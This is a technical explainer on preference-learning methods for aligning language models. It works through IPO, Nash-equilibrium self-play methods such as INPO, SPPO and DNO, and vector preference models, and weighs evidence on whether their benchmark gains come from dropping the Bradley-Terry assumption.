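| Mean log-odds (ΨPO with log-odds) | 0.56 | 1.25 | −1.81 | 0.33, 0.64, 0.03 |
| Mean win rate (ΨPO with $\Psi(q) = q$) | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.38, 0.36, 0.26 |

Mean log-odds ranks B first because of its near-certain win over C, even though most annotators prefer A to B. If B always beat C, B's score would be infinite. The Bradley-Terry fit and the mean win rate both rank A first. These two always give the same order when developers draw both responses independently from $\mu$, because the mean win rate is the Borda count. But win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the same $\beta$ keeps the win-rate policy much closer to the reference.

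### Identity preference optimisation

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is ΨPO with $\Psi(q) = q$. It maximises the policy's win rate against $\mu$, minus the KL penalty. Write $B(y)$ for the Borda count of $y$ against $\mu$, and $\Delta_\pi(y,y')$ for the policy's implicit reward gap between two responses. The partition function cancels as it does for DPO, so the optimal policy satisfies

$$\Delta_\pi(y,y') = B(y) - B(y')$$

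for every pair. A developer who knew the Borda counts could find this policy by minimising the average squared difference between the two sides.

In practice, the developer has only individual judgements. Let $I$ be 1 if the annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ and 0 otherwise. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that $I$ can replace $B(y) - B(y')$ in the squared loss without changing the best policy. To see why, write the implicit reward gap as $u(y) - u(y')$. Expanding the squares leaves only one term in which the two losses could differ in a way that depends on the policy, and that term is the same in both:

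$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u(y) - u(y'))\,I\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[u(y)\,(2B(y) - 1)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(u(y) - u(y'))(B(y) - B(y'))\big].$$

The first equality holds because $u(y)$ does not depend on $y'$, so averaging the label over opponents turns it into a Borda count. The second holds because the average Borda count is 1/2. Both require independent draws from $\mu$.

Each record can enter the loss twice, once in each order, with targets of 1 and 0. Combining the two terms and dropping constants gives the IPO loss:

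$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(\Delta_\pi(y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2\right].$$

The DPO loss on a record always falls as the implicit reward gap grows, whereas the IPO loss is lowest at a gap of 1/2 and rises beyond it. IPO therefore avoids the infinite rewards that DPO learns from deterministic preferences. If A always beats B and the reference policy is 50-50, the optimal IPO policy chooses A with probability 0.993 at $\beta = 0.1$, 0.62 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.51 at $\beta = 10$.

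However, IPO still gives each response a single score. In the example above, the gap between the scores of A and B is only 0.04, although annotators prefer A 70% of the time. In the earlier cycle, where each preference has probability 0.8, all three responses have the same Borda count under uniform sampling, so IPO leaves a uniform reference policy unchanged, as DPO does.

IPO still depends on the comparison distribution. If developers draw A and B three times as often as C, the Borda counts in that cycle are 0.59 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.41 for B. DPO learns the same order. At $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's policy answers A 62% of the time and DPO's 97%, so both arbitrarily favour A, but IPO's does so less strongly.

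If the two draws are not independent, as with Apertus 1.5, the loss still has a minimiser, but it no longer maximises the win rate against $\mu$.

### Preference games

A policy can do well against a fixed opponent and badly against others. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore let the opponent vary. With $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the probability that annotators prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$, they look for

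$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Finding the policy with the highest guaranteed win rate can be treated as a game between two players who each choose a policy. No policy can guarantee a win rate above 1/2, because the opponent can copy it. The minimax theorem implies that some policy guarantees 1/2, so no other policy beats it more than half the time. When both players use this policy, neither can gain by switching, so they are at a Nash equilibrium.

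In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) reach the same solution from social choice theory, where it has been known since the 1960s as the minimax winner. They note that it always exists if policies can randomise, and that it is the same as the reward-maximising policy when some reward function explains the preferences.

That agreement can fail when the policy class is restricted. Suppose annotators follow a Bradley-Terry model and only two policies are available. One always gives a response with reward 1, and the other gives a response with reward 10 in 20% of cases and reward 0 in the rest. The second has twice the average reward but loses 58% of comparisons with the first. Munos and colleagues also note that maximising reward and maximising win rate can conflict even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct.

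They also argue that the equilibrium represents a varied population better. In their example, one type of annotator prefers B to A, a second prefers A to C, and a third prefers C to B. Each type is indifferent about the other pairs. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium assigns A, B and C probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. A policy that maximises only the Bradley-Terry reward always chooses A, but would always choose B if the first type grew to slightly more than a third of the population.

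The contrast is weaker once the KL penalty is included. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO would answer A only 45% of the time in this example. The equilibrium's smooth response to changes in the population also depends on the cycle. If there are only two responses and 51% of people prefer the first, the equilibrium without a KL penalty always gives the first, even though 49% prefer the second.

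Training two policies against each other is often unstable and takes a lot of memory. Swamy and colleagues prove that one policy is enough. If both players start with the same policy and use the same learning rule, the symmetry of the game gives them the same update in every round. The average of the policies from all rounds then approaches the minimax winner, provided the learning rule has vanishing average regret. The paper's experiments cover simulated control tasks, not language models.

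### Iterative Nash policy optimisation

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, turn this self-play into a direct loss. Their method, INPO, solves the game with a KL penalty on both players. It starts from the reference policy and repeats four steps:

1. Generate pairs of responses from the current policy, $\pi_t$.
2. Ask a judge which response in each pair is better.
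3. Fit the next policy to these judgements with the squared loss below.
4. Use the fitted policy as $\pi_{t+1}$ and discard the old pairs.

The target of each round is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1 - \beta/\eta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\eta}\; e^{P(y \succ \pi_t)/\eta},$$

where $P(y \succ \pi_t)$ is the Borda count of $y$ against the current policy. The last factor favours responses that beat the current policy. The other two keep the new policy close to the current one, for stability, and to the reference policy. A larger $\eta$ means smaller steps.

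As with IPO, single judgements can replace the unknown Borda counts. The normalising constant cancels between two responses, and the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \frac{\beta}{\eta} \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} - \Big(1 - \frac{\beta}{\eta}\Big) \log \frac{\pi_t(y_w)}{\pi_t(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\eta}\right)^2\right].$$

When $\eta = \beta$, the current policy drops out of the formula and this becomes the IPO loss on fresh samples. Each round then replaces the current policy with the best response to it under the KL penalty, which can fail to converge when preferences are cyclic. On the cycle where online DPO rotated forever, with a reference policy of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and $\beta = 0.1$, INPO with $\eta = 0.1$ also never converges. With $\eta = 0.4$ and exact preference probabilities, the policy reaches (0.42, 0.18, 0.40) after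 three rounds and approaches the equilibrium at (0.37, 0.26, 0.37) with further rounds.

No single response beats that equilibrium more than 53% of the time, whereas B wins 75% of comparisons against the policy that DPO reaches after its first round. The 53% is slightly above the ideal 50% because the KL penalty pulls the equilibrium towards the reference policy.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the final policy converges to the equilibrium, so developers do not need to store and average earlier policies. The guarantee is of little practical use because they train for only three rounds, after which their bound on the KL divergence from the equilibrium is still at least 640 at $\beta = 0.1$. Their experiments also depart from the derivation in step 1, because they train on the best and worst of eight responses per prompt, which are not independent draws.

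### How the other algorithms differ

Other algorithms for the preference game change the opponent, the loss, or how they use win rates. The table includes self-play preference optimisation (SPPO; Wu et al., 2024) and direct Nash optimisation (DNO; Rosset et al., 2024).

| Algorithm | Opponent in each round | Policy update |
|---|---|---|
| INPO | Current policy | Squared loss on single judgements |
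| Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues | Mixture of the current and reference policies | Reinforcement learning, with the preference probability as reward |
| Swamy and colleagues' method | Current policy | Reinforcement learning, with each sample's share of wins as reward |
| SPPO | Current policy | Squared loss on estimated win rates, with no penalty towards the original reference policy |
| DNO, in theory | Current policy | Logistic loss, with targets computed from win rates |
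| DNO, in practice | Current policy and a stronger teacher model | DPO loss on pairs with clearly different ratings |

The practical version of DNO comes closest to ordinary DPO. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda et al., 2026) describes it as a form of iterative DPO that resets the reference policy in every round and selects its pairs differently. The practical version lacks the convergence guarantee of the theoretical one.

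Self-play can also miss good responses that the current policy rarely generates. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make the losses of standard iterative methods grow exponentially in $1/\beta$. The paper's alternative adds a supervised fine-tuning term and a second policy for exploration.

### Vectors instead of scalar rewards

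All these games need a judge that can express cyclic preferences. The judge is usually a language model that takes both responses as input, so each pair needs a separate call. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead process each response once and represent it as a vector.

In the simplest case, response $i$ has two coordinates, $(a_i, b_i)$, and the preference log-odds of $i$ over $j$ are

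$$s(i \succ j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j.$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, as it should. If every second coordinate is 1, the formula reduces to $a_i - a_j$, which is the Bradley-Terry model with rewards $a_i$. But three vectors of length 1.27, spaced 120 degrees apart, reproduce the 0.8 cycle exactly. With more coordinates, the model adds several terms of this form, and $2k$ coordinates can represent any log-odds among $k$ responses.

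The researchers tested the vector model, built on Gemma 2B, on four cyclic datasets they constructed from UltraFeedback ratings. In one, the response that wins on honesty beats the one that wins on truthfulness, which beats the one that wins on helpfulness, which in turn beats the first. The vector model predicted every preference correctly on all four, while a Bradley-Terry reward model scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. A scalar reward can fit only two of the three preferences in each cycle, so its accuracy can't exceed about 67% if the datasets consist of complete cycles. Because the test used new pairs of responses from the training set and the cycles were constructed, the result shows that the vector model can represent such cycles but doesn't show how often they arise.

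The vector model also scored higher on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, with 82.3% against 74.9% on Gemma 2B and 91.9% against 90.6% on Llama 3.1 8B. Cycles are unlikely to explain this, because most of the benchmark involves choosing the better of two responses to a prompt, and scalar rewards can represent any such choice. The extra coordinates may instead make the model easier to train.

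The benefits for the trained policy are doubtful. Zhang and colleagues used both kinds of judge to train Llama 3 8B with SPPO and with a variant that uses log-odds instead of win rates. After three rounds, training with the vector judge gave higher raw win rates on AlpacaEval in all four comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points. But the responses were longer, and the length-corrected win rates were lower in all four, by 1.4 to 4.5 points.

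### Whether the gains come from dropping Bradley-Terry

Several of these methods beat DPO by a wide margin on benchmarks, but little of the improvement seems to come from handling preferences that a reward function cannot represent. The INPO experiments are informative because they vary the algorithm and the judge separately. All runs below start from the same fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model and generate new responses in each of three rounds.

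| Algorithm | Judge | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | Bradley-Terry reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| Iterative DPO | Pairwise model | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | Pairwise model | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO | Bradley-Terry reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| INPO | Pairwise model | 42.6% | 37.8% |

With the Bradley-Terry judge, INPO beats iterative DPO by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval. The judge ranks responses by a scalar reward, so its labels contain no cycles, and both algorithms use fresh samples. Neither cyclic preferences nor fresh sampling can therefore explain the gain, which may come from the bounded targets of the squared loss, the extra pull towards the current policy or better tuning. Replacing the judge with a pairwise model adds another 5.0 points for INPO but only 0.2 for iterative DPO. This may reflect the pairwise model's greater accuracy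 rather than its ability to express cycles.

Tsai and colleagues provide evidence on how to build training pairs by comparing the practical version of DNO with ordinary offline DPO on the AlpacaEval prompts, with GPT-4o as opponent and judge. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the length-corrected win rate was 31.7% before training, 37.0% after DPO and 45.3% after three rounds of DNO. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the figures were 6.8%, 7.1% and 18.4%.

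Both methods use the DPO loss, so dropping Bradley-Terry cannot explain these gains. Fresh sampling may explain part of them, but the training data also differed in other ways. The DNO runs included new responses from GPT-4o, whereas offline DPO used UltraFeedback responses from older models. In separate runs on Llama, each of three changes lowered the score by 6 to 10 points: removing the GPT-4o responses, no longer reusing pairs from earlier rounds, and keeping only pairs in which GPT-4o's response won. Generating one response per prompt instead of seven changed the score by at most about 2 points.

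GPT-4o also rated the training responses, which probably favours DNO in the evaluation. Each configuration had only one run. The increase in Mistral's average response length, from 1,375 to 7,506 characters, is another concern.

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) reports the most direct test. They trained Pythia 2.8B by reinforcement learning on two datasets, varying the function $\Psi$, the strength of the KL penalty, and the preference model, which either assumed Bradley-Terry, did not assume it, or was the exact model that had labelled the data. They then used the labelling model to measure win rates against the starting policy.

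No choice of $\Psi$ or preference model was consistently better. The highest win rate on each dataset, 70.5% and 66.7%, came from a Bradley-Terry reward with the log-odds objective, which is ordinary RLHF, but its lead was negligible. The reduction in a run's training loss predicted its win rate much better than either choice did. The experiment used a small model, a fixed opponent and PPO, so a direct loss or a preference game might behave differently. Still, the results suggest that optimisation difficulties can easily hide any benefit from a better preference model.

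Zhang and Ranganath also show that DPO or IPO loss can fall without the win rate rising, partly because the policy may shift towards bad responses that nobody compared. They recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate instead of loss.

### Costs

A pairwise judge needs more calls than a reward model. A reward model can find the best and worst of eight responses in eight calls, one per response. Comparing every pair with a judge takes 28 calls, or 56 if each pair is judged in both orders to cancel position bias. INPO's knockout tournament reduces the 28 calls to 11, but if the judge's preferences form a cycle, the winner depends on how the responses are paired. SPPO estimates a win rate for each response, so it cannot use the tournament.

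Game-based methods also give up much of DPO's simplicity, because developers must generate and judge new responses in every round. Munos and colleagues argue that a pairwise preference model depends less on the comparison distribution than a reward model does, since it can learn each pair's probability separately. This holds only for pairs that the training data cover or that the model generalises to correctly, and self-play keeps producing new pairs.

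The equilibrium may also be a mixture, so two users who ask the same question can get different answers. That may suit a request for a poem, but not a factual question where the preference cycle comes from a judge's mistakes. The guarantee applies only to responses sampled from the full mixture. Tsai and colleagues evaluated their models at a temperature of 0.001, which almost always selects the most likely next token, so their benchmark scores do not measure how well a randomised policy performs.

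### The case for keeping Bradley-Terry

Sun and colleagues defend the Bradley-Terry model as a practical tool, arguing that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. They call this requirement order consistency. If a developer generates 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, any increasing transformation of the true reward selects the same response, so wrong preference probabilities do no harm. Sun and colleagues also show that a model that agrees with noisy labels often enough will usually agree with the true order too.

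A Bradley-Terry fit can rank responses correctly even when the model is misspecified. Suppose that whenever annotators prefer one response to another, the preferred response also does better against every third response. It then has a higher Borda count under any sampling distribution, so the fit ranks all the responses correctly if developers draw both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution. This condition on wins holds whenever annotators share a reward and choose through a fixed increasing link, such as the probit, although the fitted reward gaps are still wrong.

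The condition fails in the example with probabilities of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.60, where the fit reversed B and C when most comparisons involved A. It also fails for any cycle of preferences, because a cycle has no correct order to preserve. Sun and colleagues exclude cycles by assuming that each response has a true utility.

Order consistency is also too weak a requirement for DPO, because the KL-penalised optimum depends on the gaps between rewards as well as their order. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0 give the best response a probability of 0.49, while rewards of 2, 0.1 and 0 give it 0.78. A developer using two-stage RLHF can keep the reward model and use it to select the best of several samples, which requires only the order, whereas a DPO policy's probabilities already depend on the fitted gaps.

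If only the order of responses matters, developers can learn a reward without assuming Bradley-Terry. Sun and colleagues propose training an ordinary classifier to predict, from a response alone, whether it won its comparison, and using the predicted log-odds of winning as the reward. For independently drawn pairs, an ideal classifier would learn the log-odds of the Borda count. It would therefore rank responses in the same order as the Bradley-Terry fit and IPO, and its ranking would likewise depend on which responses developers choose to compare.
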